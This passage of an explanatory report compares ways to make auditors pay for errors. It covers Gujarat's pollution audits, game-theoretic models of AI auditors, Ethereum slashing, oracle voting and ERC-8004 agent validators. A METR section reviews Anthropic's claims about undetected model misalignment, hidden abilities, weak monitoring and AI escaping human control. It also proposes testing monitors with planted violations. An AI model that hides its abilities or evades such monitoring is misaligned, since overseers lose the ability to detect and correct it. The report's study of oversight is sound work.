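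Notified bodies must also take out "appropriate liability insurance", unless their government assumes the liability under national law or carries out the assessment itself. Article 31 sets no minimum sum and does not specify whether the policy must cover claims by injured people as well as by developers, how large the deductible may be, or whether an insurer may exclude gross negligence. A €1 million policy and a €100 million one could both count as appropriate, depending on what a national authority accepts. Insurers are also unlikely to offer careful certifiers lower premiums for now, because AI certification has almost no claims history that insurers could use to tell them from careless ones.

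As with medical devices, the right to sue a certifier depends largely on national law, and the duty to insure does not create one. The AI Act's text, published by the Emerging Technology Observatory, lists protecting health, safety and fundamental rights among its aims, so a German court might extend its 2020 reasoning to people harmed by a badly certified AI system. The Commission has withdrawn a proposed directive on AI liability that would have made some lawsuits easier. A new EU law on defective products covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but it targets manufacturers and sellers rather than certifiers.

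### Evaluators of general-purpose models

METR and Apollo Research do not become notified bodies under these rules when they test frontier models. The AI Act covers general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, in a separate chapter. Developers of the most powerful ones must evaluate them and reduce serious risks, but do not need a certificate before release. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026.

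Developers can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to use qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find a suitable evaluator. The code does not require evaluators to carry liability insurance or put up a deposit, and they do not need a government license. An evaluator's liability for a careless mistake depends on its contract with the developer and on national law.

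If governments later increase evaluators' exposure to lawsuits, the few qualified organisations might all decline to test a model. The code's exception for developers that cannot find an evaluator would then let the developer release the model without an outside evaluation, as long as it had searched early enough and allowed for the extra uncertainty in its own risk assessment.

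## Changing who pays: pollution auditors in Gujarat and the AI evaluator METR

Accountants, rating agencies and safety certifiers can lose money over a bad report, but the company they judge usually still chooses and pays them. In 2009, four economists and the environmental regulator of the western Indian state of Gujarat changed that arrangement for about half of the factories in a two-year experiment. The researchers assigned the auditors and paid them from a common fund, and other engineers re-tested some of their readings. In the second year, auditors with inaccurate readings earned less. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that auditors became much more honest and that the factories polluted less.

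### Readings just below the limit

The Gujarat High Court created the audit scheme in 1996. Each year, plants likely to pollute heavily had to hire a certified private firm to audit them. The firm's staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could withdraw its certificate for an inaccurate report. A plant that filed no report risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

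The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants paid an average of about 24,000 (roughly $480), and some audits reportedly sold for as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the samples.

Near the end of the experiment, the researchers sent engineers to re-test plants still under the old system. The engineers took the same measurements in the same places as the auditors, who had not expected a check. Auditors had reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for airborne particles of 150 milligrams per cubic metre, but 59% of the re-tests exceeded it. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

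The false readings clustered just below the limit. For airborne particles, 73% of auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the legal maximum, compared with 19% of the re-tests. A reading in that range shows the plant complying without looking suspiciously good. If the readings had clustered there because plants aimed for that range to save money on pollution control, or because the regulator set the limit to suit them, the re-tests would have clustered there too. Auditors also reported fewer very low readings than the re-tests found, probably because it was cheaper to write down a standard figure than to take a sample.

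Plant operators knew when the auditor was coming but not when the re-testers were, so some may have run their filters harder on audit days. That could explain some of the low readings, but not why so many were just under the limit.

### Four changes at once

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. A random draw put 233 of them under the new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

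- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not replace it.
- The auditor received a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever it reported.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges re-tested a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days after the audit visit.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

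To measure accuracy, the researchers subtracted the re-test reading from the auditor's reading for each pollutant, scaled the result by how much readings of that pollutant normally vary, and averaged across pollutants. A perfect match scored zero, so an auditor had no reason to exaggerate pollution to be safe, as rating agencies seem to have done with credit risk after 2010.

An auditor that fell from the top group to the bottom lost a third of its fee. This is a small sum compared with the lawsuits against EY or TÜV Rheinland, but the auditor was far more likely to lose it. An auditor that made 15 visits in a year, each with an independent 20% chance of a re-test, had about a 96% chance of at least one re-test. The resulting score set the auditor's pay for every plant in the scheme, not only those the engineers had re-tested.

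In both years, more auditors volunteered to work on these terms than the researchers needed, probably because the fee was well above the market price and they could lose only part of it. They also had little room to narrow the scope of their work, since the rules fixed the format of the report and the pollutants to measure.

### More honest reports and less pollution

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29% of readings to roughly 5%. It did not eliminate them, and auditors still reported too many readings just under the limit for airborne particles:

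| Share of particle readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Re-tests |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. The same firm reported higher pollution at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. The result therefore cannot be due to the scheme attracting firms that were more honest. The firms already knew how to take accurate readings, and did so more often under the new terms.

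About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants and found it 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). For one common measure of water pollution, a change of only 0.13 standard deviations equals almost 90% of the legal limit. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimated effect by between a third and almost half, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

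The share of readings within the limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% where pollution was over ten times the limit. Plants seem to have responded to honest reports when they expected the regulator to act on them. An AI developer may likewise ignore an accurate evaluation if no regulator, insurer or customer will act on it.

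Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300, mostly from cleaner air and water. They warn that these figures depend on strong assumptions.

### Which change made the difference?

The experiment shows that the whole package worked, but not how much each part contributed. The sample was too small to test the parts separately, and some would probably fail on their own. For instance, a central fund would not stop plants from seeking lenient auditors if the plants could still choose whom to hire.

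Accuracy pay started a year after the other changes, which provides some evidence of its separate effect. Reported pollution at plants under the new system fell during the first year, probably because the plants were cleaning up. When accuracy pay began, reported pollution at these plants jumped by 0.26 standard deviations compared with plants under the old system, which suggests that auditors had still been hiding some pollution. But the researchers did not randomly choose which auditors would receive accuracy pay, so this conclusion assumes that nothing else changed at the same time for only one group of plants.

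Higher fees alone probably don't explain the change. The new fee was 21,000 rupees more than the average price under the old system, but Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the measurements added 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs. An auditor interested only in that year's profit would have taken the higher fee and kept inventing numbers. Even the 17,500-rupee gap between the best and worst accuracy pay would not have covered the extra work. Auditors probably also worried about losing future assignments or their certificates once someone was checking their readings. This is encouraging for AI evaluation, because if a failed check also threatens future business, the money directly at risk may not need to cover the whole cost of careful work.

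The experiment ended after two years. The regulator reportedly adopted random assignment more widely in 2015, but no one seems to have later measured whether auditors stayed honest. Duflo and colleagues warn that the effect could fade if re-testers began colluding with auditors. The engineering colleges that did the re-testing had little reason to collude during the experiment, since they never audited these plants themselves. In AI evaluation, the re-testers would probably come from the same small group of organisations as the original evaluators.

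### Paying AI auditors for catching unsafe developers

Gujarat's auditors could earn the top fee whether a plant was clean or dirty, as long as their readings were accurate. A government might instead pay AI auditors a reward for each unsafe developer they catch. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) uses game theory to show how such rewards could backfire.

In the model, the government requires every AI company to have an auditor. Each auditor first decides whether to invest in good tests. A careful auditor has some chance of catching an unsafe company (60% in the main example), while a careless one catches nothing. Careful work leaves the auditor one unit of money worse off than careless work.

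In the model, the companies are racing to release a new AI system. A company that skips safety work moves faster and is more likely to win, but risks a disaster. If an auditor catches the company, it has to slow down. The companies can see how good their auditor is before they decide whether to skip safety work, so they can take risks only when the auditor is careless. The model is most relevant where society would prefer companies to be safe but competition pushes them to take risks.

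An earlier version of *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) gives the payoffs for each way of paying auditors. The table uses the paper's example payment of 1.2 units and assumes that companies behave safely only when their auditor is careful.

| How the government pays | Careful auditor's profit | Careless auditor's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1 | 0 |
| A flat fee of 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
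| A reward of 1.2 for catching an unsafe company | −1 | 0 |
| A fee of 1.2, withdrawn if the auditor misses an unsafe company | 0.2 | 0 |

A flat fee fails because it pays a careful and a careless auditor the same amount, so the careless one is always one unit better off, however large the fee. The reward for catching unsafe companies fails because companies behave well when they see a careful auditor. That auditor has nobody to catch and never earns back the cost of its tests. Auditors then stop investing, and the companies start taking risks again.

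The last scheme works because the careful auditor gets paid for deterring unsafe behaviour even when it finds nothing wrong. In general, careful work pays when

g > (r<sub>l</sub> − r<sub>h</sub>) / (1 − p<sub>l</sub>²).

Here g is the fee, r<sub>l</sub> − r<sub>h</sub> is the extra profit from being careless before any government payment, and p<sub>l</sub> is a careless auditor's chance of catching an unsafe company. The model squares this chance because two companies compete, and if both are unsafe, the auditor must catch both to keep its fee. If careless auditors catch nothing, the fee has to be larger than the cost of being careful, which is one unit. If they catch half of unsafe companies, the fee has to be at least a third larger than that cost, because a careless auditor has a one in four chance of keeping it.

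Bova and colleagues also simulated what happens when auditors and companies copy their more successful competitors. With rewards for catching unsafe companies, nearly all auditors became careless. With a fee that the government could withdraw, many, but not all, became careful. If most companies became safe regardless of the auditor, auditors could save money by cutting back on tests, which let unsafe companies return. A very large fee would keep more auditors careful but would also slow down companies whose systems posed little risk.

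Withdrawing a fee after a missed fault puts the auditor's money at risk only if someone discovers the miss. The first section's model, from Bova and colleagues, assumes that the government discovers every miss. If it instead discovers a miss with probability d, a careless auditor keeps its fee with probability 1 − d, and careful work pays only if the fee g is greater than 1/d. With d at 30%, the fee has to exceed 3.3 units instead of one. The government therefore needs its own way of finding unsafe systems, or the fee must be very high.

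The real market also differs from the model in ways that would make the scheme less effective. Bova et al. simulated 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. Reducing the auditors to about ten made no difference, but reducing the companies to about ten weakened the benefit. Frontier AI has even fewer developers. The model also matches companies with auditors, so a developer cannot reject a careful auditor and hire a lenient one. In practice developers can, and the Gujarat researchers assigned auditors at random to prevent this kind of choice.

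### METR's funding

METR, a nonprofit evaluator, resembles the Gujarat auditors in that the companies it assesses do not pay its fees. METR says on its website that donors provide most of its money and that it has never accepted funding from AI companies. Its donors include foundations, individuals and the British government's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office. METR also turns down donations from employees of frontier AI companies, though it used to accept some, according to an older forum post by its founder, Beth Barnes.

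Like any donor-funded evaluator, METR still depends on developers for access. They also give it significant free use of their models for evaluations, research and engineering.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too small to oversee Anthropic and too close to it socially. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to step aside. He also points out that Anthropic can take away any authority it gives METR. A central fund would not remove these social ties or stop Anthropic from taking that authority away.

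Nobody fines METR if it gets an assessment wrong, and it has not put up a deposit. Its reviews of Anthropic therefore show how critical an evaluator can be without a financial penalty for error.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic published a *Risk Report* on the dangers posed by its models. One section argued that the models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against Anthropic's intentions. Its main claims included that the models probably had no strong hidden abilities, that severe undetected misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the possible harm.

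On 20 October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers called their review "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and could not check Anthropic's claims against its raw data or run their own tests inside the company.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the overall level of risk as of July 2026, but they attributed this mainly to the limits of what the models could do, not to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

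Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic removed nothing and that they made only minor changes after its feedback, which did not affect their conclusions. METR does not seem to have lost its access because of the criticism. Five days before the review came out, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's.

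In May, METR had already said that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from AI systems automating AI research (METR, 2026). METR then wrote an updated review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public report. An evaluator can therefore get a developer to improve its case without threatening a penalty.

METR published two more assessments on 5 November, this time with much deeper access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The other, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely share its broad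 conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep confidential information from helping other developers.

METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and to say whether its own conclusions depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that something is missing, but they cannot check METR's reasoning. A second evaluator without the same access could not repeat the work either.

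### What METR's reviews can and cannot prove

These reviews are evidence that evaluators can criticise a developer even when silence would not cost them money. METR had other reasons to be honest, including its reputation, its donors' expectations and its staff's concern about AI risk. But there were only a handful of reviews, all of one developer that had agreed to them. A developer that allows outside criticism may have less to hide than one that refuses, and the public might not learn about a review that a developer had vetoed.

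Nobody can know, either, whether METR would have been harsher if it did not need Anthropic's permission. In Gujarat, the re-tests showed how far auditors' reports were from the truth, and the plants still under the old system showed what would have happened without the reform. METR's reviews have neither comparison, and whether a review is critical or favourable does not show whether it is accurate.

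The October conclusion would also be very hard to penalise. METR thought that the risk was low but the evidence was inadequate, so even if something went wrong, it could say that it had warned about the evidence. This may well have been the most honest conclusion available, but paying METR according to its accuracy would require a more specific claim to check.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) explains why this is difficult. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make safety claims that outsiders can clearly confirm or disprove. Gujarat, by contrast, had legal limits and standard instruments, so two teams could measure the same chimney and expect similar results.

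Accuracy pay could still work for parts of an AI evaluation. For example, an evaluator might report that a developer's monitoring system caught 90% of a fixed set of planted violations. A second team could run the same test on the same version, and if its result was very different, the first evaluator could lose part of its fee or forfeit a bond. The broader judgement of whether the risk is acceptable would have to stay outside the scheme. Otherwise, evaluators would have a reason to report only what a second team could easily reproduce.

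Random assignment would also need changes. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year when auditors need a lot of time to learn a client's business, as they do with frontier AI companies. A fund could pay several qualified evaluators and assign one to each developer for perhaps two or three years. Developers would still have to accept whichever evaluator they got.

The regulator in Gujarat could order plants to accept an assigned auditor, but in each of the two years about 30% of the plants in the new system filed no audit report, about the same as before the experiment. Some said the rules did not apply to them, and others had closed or chose to risk a penalty. An AI developer that has only made a voluntary promise can refuse much more easily. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, a central fund could protect METR's income, but METR would still lose the access it needs to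 do the work.

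## Ethereum and blockchain oracles: automatic loss of a deposit

In Gujarat, an auditor could lose part of its fee only after someone re-tested a chimney. Ethereum, the blockchain behind the cryptocurrency ether (ETH), imposes penalties without a re-test, court or regulator. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep jointly. On Ethereum, the operators of these computers, called validators, lock up deposits. The software confiscates part of a deposit if its owner contradicts itself in one of a few precisely defined ways, a penalty known as slashing. Other projects have tried to extend slashing to disputed facts about the world and, more recently, to the work of AI agents. In those cases, somebody has to judge what happened before anyone can lose a deposit.

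### How a validator contradicts itself

Every 12 seconds, Ethereum's software picks a validator at random to propose a block, which is a batch of new transactions. Other validators vote on which blocks belong in the ledger. Each vote links a checkpoint that the validator already accepts, called the source, to a later one that it wants to confirm, called the target. Once validators with two-thirds of all deposits vote for the same link, the target is on its way to becoming final, and reversing it would cost an attacker a large amount of money.

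Offchain Labs' *Slashing*, a guide from the developers of a program that validators run, lists three offences:

- signing two different blocks for the same 12-second slot;
- signing two different votes for the same target;
- signing a vote that surrounds another, such as one from checkpoint 2 to 5 and one from checkpoint 3 to 4.

A validator that signs two blocks or two votes for the same position is backing two versions of history. A surrounding vote does the same less obviously. For example, a validator that votes from checkpoint 3 to checkpoint 4 accepts 3 as settled, but if it also votes from 2 to 5, it can support a history in which 3 and 4 never happened. If enough validators did this, two incompatible ledgers could both become final, and a thief could spend the same money in each.

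Every block and vote carries a digital signature that only the holder of the validator's secret key can produce. Two contradictory messages with valid signatures are therefore complete proof of a violation. Anyone can check the signatures and the contradiction in a fraction of a second, without knowing what the validator intended or whether anybody lost money. In the first section's model, d is close to 1, and a validator that keeps its key safe and runs only one copy of it has almost no risk of a wrongful penalty.

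An AI evaluator could accept a similar rule. If it signed a private report that a model had failed a test and a public report that the model had passed, the two reports would prove that it had contradicted itself. But the rule would not catch a single false report that contradicts nothing else the evaluator has signed.

### What a slashed validator loses

Ethereum changed its penalties in the Pectra upgrade of May 2025. Under the current rules, set out in Ethereum's *Electra -- The Beacon Chain*, a validator needs at least 32 ETH to start, and up to 2,048 ETH can count towards its votes and rewards. A slashed validator immediately loses 1/4,096 of its deposit, or about 0.008 ETH out of 32. It also has to leave, but cannot withdraw the rest of its deposit for about 36 days. During that time it pays the usual penalties for missing votes, which the staking company Figment, in *Beyond the Basics*,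 puts at about 0.05 ETH.

The immediate penalty used to be 1/32 of a validator's stake, and no validator could have more than 32 ETH at stake. At that rate, a validator with 2,048 ETH would have lost 64 ETH over one mistake, but it now loses 0.5 ETH. *Slashing penalty analysis; EIP-7251* (Neuder and Monnot, 2023) had described this extra risk as the main concern about allowing larger deposits, and recommended gentler penalties. Ethereum's designers reduced the penalty because a company running hundreds of 32-ETH validators would otherwise have had good reason to refuse to merge them.

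A third penalty, the correlation penalty, follows 18 days after the slashing. It depends on how many other validators the software slashed in the 18 days before and after. If B is the validator's deposit, S is all the stake slashed in that period and T is the total stake on the network, the penalty is

B × min(3S / T, 1).

The table assumes that validators have staked 36 million ETH in total.

| Stake slashed in the same period | Penalty on a 32 ETH deposit | Penalty on a 2,048 ETH deposit |
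|---|---|---|
| This validator alone | Less than 0.0001 ETH | 0.35 ETH |
| 1% of all stake | 0.96 ETH | 61.4 ETH |
| 10% of all stake | 9.6 ETH | 614 ETH |
| A third or more | 32 ETH | 2,048 ETH |

One validator contradicting itself is probably an accident, but thousands doing so in the same month may be an attack. Two incompatible ledgers can both become final only if at least a third of the stake breaks the rules, and the penalty takes the whole deposit at that same threshold.

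So far, Ethereum has mostly slashed validators for accidents. eth2book's *Slashing*, a chapter of Benjamin Edgington's technical guide to Ethereum, attributes every known slashing but one to an operator running the same keys on two machines, perhaps as a backup. The exception was a validator that attacked a service that passes blocks between participants. Ethereum has slashed only about 500 of more than a million validators since 2020. In September 2025 it slashed 39 in one day, again apparently because operators had duplicated their keys. If each had 32 ETH at stake, the correlation penalty was about 0.003 ETH per validator.

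A lone validator gains almost nothing by voting twice, so the lack of deliberate attacks is weak evidence that slashing deters them. The threat of slashing matters most for a coordinated attack, which nobody has tried on this scale. Edgington thought the old immediate penalty fell too hard on small operators who had set up their machines badly, and argued for abolishing it.

A correlation penalty for AI evaluators could discourage them from all using the same test suite and missing the same flaw. But a flaw that every evaluator misses might have been one that nobody could find. With only a handful of firms in the field, the penalty could also bankrupt all of them at once.

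### Paying voters to agree

An oracle is a service that supplies a blockchain with facts from outside it, such as who won an election. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) explains how one oracle, UMA, settles on an answer. Someone proposes an answer and puts up a bond. The answer stands if nobody disputes it within a set period, between two hours and two days. If someone disputes it, holders of the UMA token vote, which takes 48 to 96 hours. They vote in secret and reveal their votes afterwards, and those who voted incorrectly lose some of the tokens they staked.

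People dispute only about 1.5% of proposed answers, but some of the undisputed answers may still be wrong. A challenger has to risk money too, so someone who expects the vote to go the wrong way has no financial reason to object.

Kleros, a similar system, works more like a court. It draws a small jury at random from people who have staked its token, and those who staked more are more likely to be drawn. Jurors who vote with the majority share the fees and some of the minority's deposits. The losing party can pay to appeal to a jury about twice as large, and jurors count as "right" if their votes match the final ruling.

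Both systems pay voters to match the majority because the software has no other measure of the truth. The hope is that the true answer is the obvious one for strangers to agree on, which economists call a Schelling point. Consider a voter who knows the true answer, cares only about money and has too few tokens to affect the result. The voter gains R by matching the majority and loses K otherwise. If q is the chance that the majority picks the false answer, voting honestly pays (1 − q)R − qK on average, while voting for the false answer pays qR − (1 − q)K. Honesty pays more when

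q < 1/2.

The condition no longer depends on R or K. A larger deposit makes voters try harder to guess what everyone else will say, but it does not make them more willing to tell an unpopular truth.

This would be a serious problem for a panel judging AI evaluators. Suppose one member spends a month on a model and finds a hidden flaw that the others are unlikely to notice. That member would have the best information on the panel, but would expect to be outvoted and to lose money for reporting the flaw.

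Voting also makes some bribes cheap. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, described one in 2015. Suppose voters gain $10 for matching the majority and lose $10 otherwise. A briber promises $21 to anyone who votes for the false answer and ends up in the minority. Such a voter would come out $11 ahead, compared with $10 for voting honestly. If the false answer wins, its supporters gain $10 and honest voters lose $10. Voting for the false answer therefore pays better either way. If everyone does so, the false answer wins and the briber pays nothing.

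In practice, voters might ignore the offer because they want their tokens to keep their value or because they dislike cheating. Random juries and appeals also make such a bribe harder to arrange. But a few large token holders may be able to decide a vote without bribing anyone. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on blockchain prediction markets, reports that in October 2025 the five largest voters in UMA controlled 45.6% of the votes and the top 13 controlled more than 65%, enough to pass a decision. It also warns that voters may be afraid to vote for the truth if they see large holders back a false answer early on.

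UMA's designers wanted buying control of the vote to cost more than anyone could gain from a false answer. Whether it does depends on how much money is at stake in the answers, and that amount can grow much faster than the value of the token. If a successful attack makes the token's price fall, the next attack is cheaper.

### The Ukraine minerals ruling

Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events, uses UMA to settle its markets. One market asked whether Ukraine would agree to Donald Trump's proposed minerals deal before April 2025. People traded about $7 million on it, but proposing an answer required a bond of only $750. *Polymarket, UMA Communities Lock Horns After $7M Ukraine Bet Resolves* reports that the implied chance of a deal jumped from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March, although the two countries had not announced an agreement. Someone had disputed the answer "yes",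 but the token-holders upheld it. The two governments did not sign a deal until 30 April.

Many users blamed the account BornTooLate.eth, which had staked about 1.3 million UMA tokens and was one of the five largest voters. It voted "yes", but probably could not have decided the result alone. If the five largest voters together held less than half the votes, as they did that October, others must have supported the same answer. *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker* found no sign that any participant had made a large profit, which also counts against a planned fraud. The question was also somewhat ambiguous, because Ukrainian officials had said in February that they had agreed on terms, before a meeting at the White House went badly.

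Even if nobody cheated, the ruling shows a weakness in how UMA penalizes voters. UMA treats a vote as incorrect if it differs from the result, so the people who voted "no" stood to lose tokens. Polymarket admitted that the ruling was unexpected and that the market had closed too soon, but it denied that this was a "market failure" and refused to give refunds. UMA's supporters said the system had worked as intended.

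UMA later restricted who could propose answers for Polymarket, which should reduce careless proposals, but token-holders still made the final decision. In June 2026, they had to settle a $345 million market by deciding whether an interim agreement between the United States and Iran counted as a "permanent" end to hostilities. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) reports that nine holders controlled half the voting power. A lawsuit the next month alleged that Polymarket's process for settling bets was open to manipulation (Vigna, 2026, *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*).

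A panel of AI evaluators would face the same difficulty with words such as "safe" or "adequate", and would probably have fewer members than UMA has large voters. Some panel members might also work for the developer whose model is in dispute, much as UMA's voters can hold bets in the markets they settle.

### Faults that observers can agree on

EigenLayer, a system that lets Ethereum validators pledge their deposits to other services too, handles a dishonest majority differently. Its 2024 white paper on the EIGEN token distinguishes objective faults from "intersubjective" ones. An objective fault can be proved by software, such as signing two conflicting blocks. A fault is intersubjective if software cannot prove it but nearly all reasonable observers would agree that it happened. For example, if an oracle reported that one bitcoin was worth one dollar, anyone could see from the market that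 this was false.

For intersubjective faults, EigenLayer proposes splitting the token instead of holding a vote. A challenger puts up a large deposit and creates a new version of EIGEN in which the accused lose their tokens. Users and exchanges then decide which version to accept. If they accept the new one, the old tokens lose most of their value, including those held by a majority that had voted to protect itself. If they reject it, the challenger loses the deposit.

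Splitting EIGEN prevents the majority from declaring itself innocent, but it is so disruptive that it makes sense only for large and obvious faults. EigenLayer switched on ordinary slashing in April 2025, with each service setting its own conditions. Nobody seems to have split EIGEN over an intersubjective fault yet.

Some misconduct in AI evaluation might fit these categories. If an evaluator claimed to have run 500 tests but the developer's logs showed none, observers could agree that it was at fault, and signed logs could perhaps prove it. Competent experts can disagree about whether an evaluator spent enough time looking for a dangerous capability, so an inadequate search fits neither category. Confidentiality is another obstacle. Anyone can look up the price of bitcoin, but if only two or three organisations have deep access to a model, there are hardly any independent observers.

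### Who checks when errors are rare?

All these schemes rely on someone looking for errors. On Ethereum this is easy, because a computer only has to compare signatures, and one honest watcher is enough for the whole network. eth2book points out that the person who finds the evidence gets no separate reward. The validator that puts the evidence in a block collects the reward, and could easily copy someone else's report to get it. Volunteers have still reported offences quickly.

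That is less likely to work when checking is expensive. Suppose re-running a long computation costs a checker $100 and one answer in 10,000 is wrong. The checker would need a reward of $1 million per error to break even. If nobody pays that much, checkers stop checking, and people can get away with false answers. Loi Luu and colleagues named this the verifier's dilemma in 2015. Rewards for catching unsafe AI companies failed for a similar reason in Bova and colleagues' model.

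In 2017 Jason Teutsch and Christian Reitwießner proposed Truebit, a system for buying computation from strangers. A "solver" does the work, submits the answer and locks up a deposit. Anyone who disagrees with the answer can challenge it. The two sides then narrow down where their calculations first differ, until only one small step remains. The blockchain performs that step itself, which shows who was wrong without repeating the whole job.

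To give people a reason to check, Truebit occasionally forces a solver to submit a wrong answer on purpose. Random numbers decide when, and checkers cannot tell in advance. Anyone who catches the planted error wins a jackpot, while the solver proves that the error was compulsory and keeps its deposit. If e is the share of answers that are wrong, J is the jackpot and c is the cost of a check, checking pays when

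e × J ≥ c.

If one answer in 100 contains a planted error and checking an answer costs $100, checking pays for itself on average when the jackpot is at least $10,000. The reward no longer depends on real cheating, so people have a reason to check even when every solver is honest.

One person could try to win more by posing as several checkers, so Truebit shrinks each checker's payment as more of them make the same challenge. If k checkers challenge an answer, each receives J / 2<sup>k−1</sup>, where J is the jackpot. Two checkers get half the jackpot each, but three get a quarter each, so one person posing as three would collect three-quarters of the jackpot instead of all of it.

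Collusion is harder to prevent. A solver knows when it has been required to make an error and could tell a friend, who would win the jackpot without checking anything else. The planted errors must also resemble real ones, or checkers will learn to recognise them and look only for those. It is easier to plant a realistic wrong number in a long calculation than a realistic flaw in an AI system.

### Validators for the work of AI agents

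Some developers now want to use stakes to check the work of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks and can hire and pay one another. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes a common standard for deciding which agents to trust. It has three public registries. One gives each agent an identity, another records reviews by its clients, and the third records checks by independent validators (not the validators that maintain Ethereum). A validator might put up a stake and re-run an agent's work, or verify a cryptographic proof that the agent ran a certain program. The validator then scores the work from 0 to 100.

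A fuller version of the standard, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, requires the agent's owner or operator to request the check and name the validator. This recreates the conflict of interest in client-paid audits, because an agent can look for a lenient validator. The standard also leaves rewards and slashing to whoever builds the checking service, so a validator that gives a score of 100 may have put down a large deposit or none.

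Re-running the work might not expose a bad answer either. The standard gives medical diagnosis as one example of a high-stakes task. If a model gives the wrong diagnosis, a second run of the same model on the same data may well give the same one. The validator could then truthfully confirm that the agent had run the model as promised, even though the diagnosis was wrong. An AI safety evaluation has to find out whether the output is harmful, which requires a different kind of check.

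*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers the standard's use on three blockchains from its launch on 29 January 2026 until 13 May. People had registered more than 170,000 agents, but most registrations were placeholders. Only 3% of registrations on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description and at least one working service.

The reviews were no more reliable. Faking or destroying a reputation typically cost about five and a half cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains. Between 59% and 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, showed signs of being fake accounts working together. Without their reviews, 87% of the rated agents on Base had no valid feedback. Reputation can add to the money an evaluator has at risk only if a bad record is hard to erase. On these blockchains, anyone could start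 again under a new name or buy better reviews for a few cents.

Xiong and colleagues could not study the validation registry because they found no confirmed deployment of it on a main network, where transactions involve real money. 0G Labs (2026), which runs a blockchain for AI applications, listed only the identity and reputation registries when it announced in July that it had adopted the standard. According to the notes to the standard's code, in *erc 8004 contracts*, the specification for validation is still under revision.

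Several developers have built their own versions. In *ERC-8004*, the standard's public discussion thread, AgentChain's developers describe a method much like Truebit's. An agent locks up collateral and delivers its result, which anyone then has at least 24 hours to challenge. The two sides can narrow a dispute over a computation of four billion steps to a single step in 11 rounds, and the loser forfeits its bond to the winner. AgentChain's connection to ERC-8004 was on a test network, where tokens have no real value.

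AgentBond, another project in the thread, handles disputes over quality by having reviewers compare a client's request with what the agent delivered. If two out of three side with the client, the client receives the agent's bond. The description includes no penalty for a reviewer who judges badly. This project was also running on a test network. Smart-contract auditors who stake money on their own code reviews come closer to putting the judge's money at risk.

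As of late 2026, no validator is known to have lost a deposit for misjudging an AI output. This is not evidence that validators judge well, because the validation system is so little used in practice that they have had few chances to lose money by judging badly.

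## Smart-contract auditors who stake money on their own reviews

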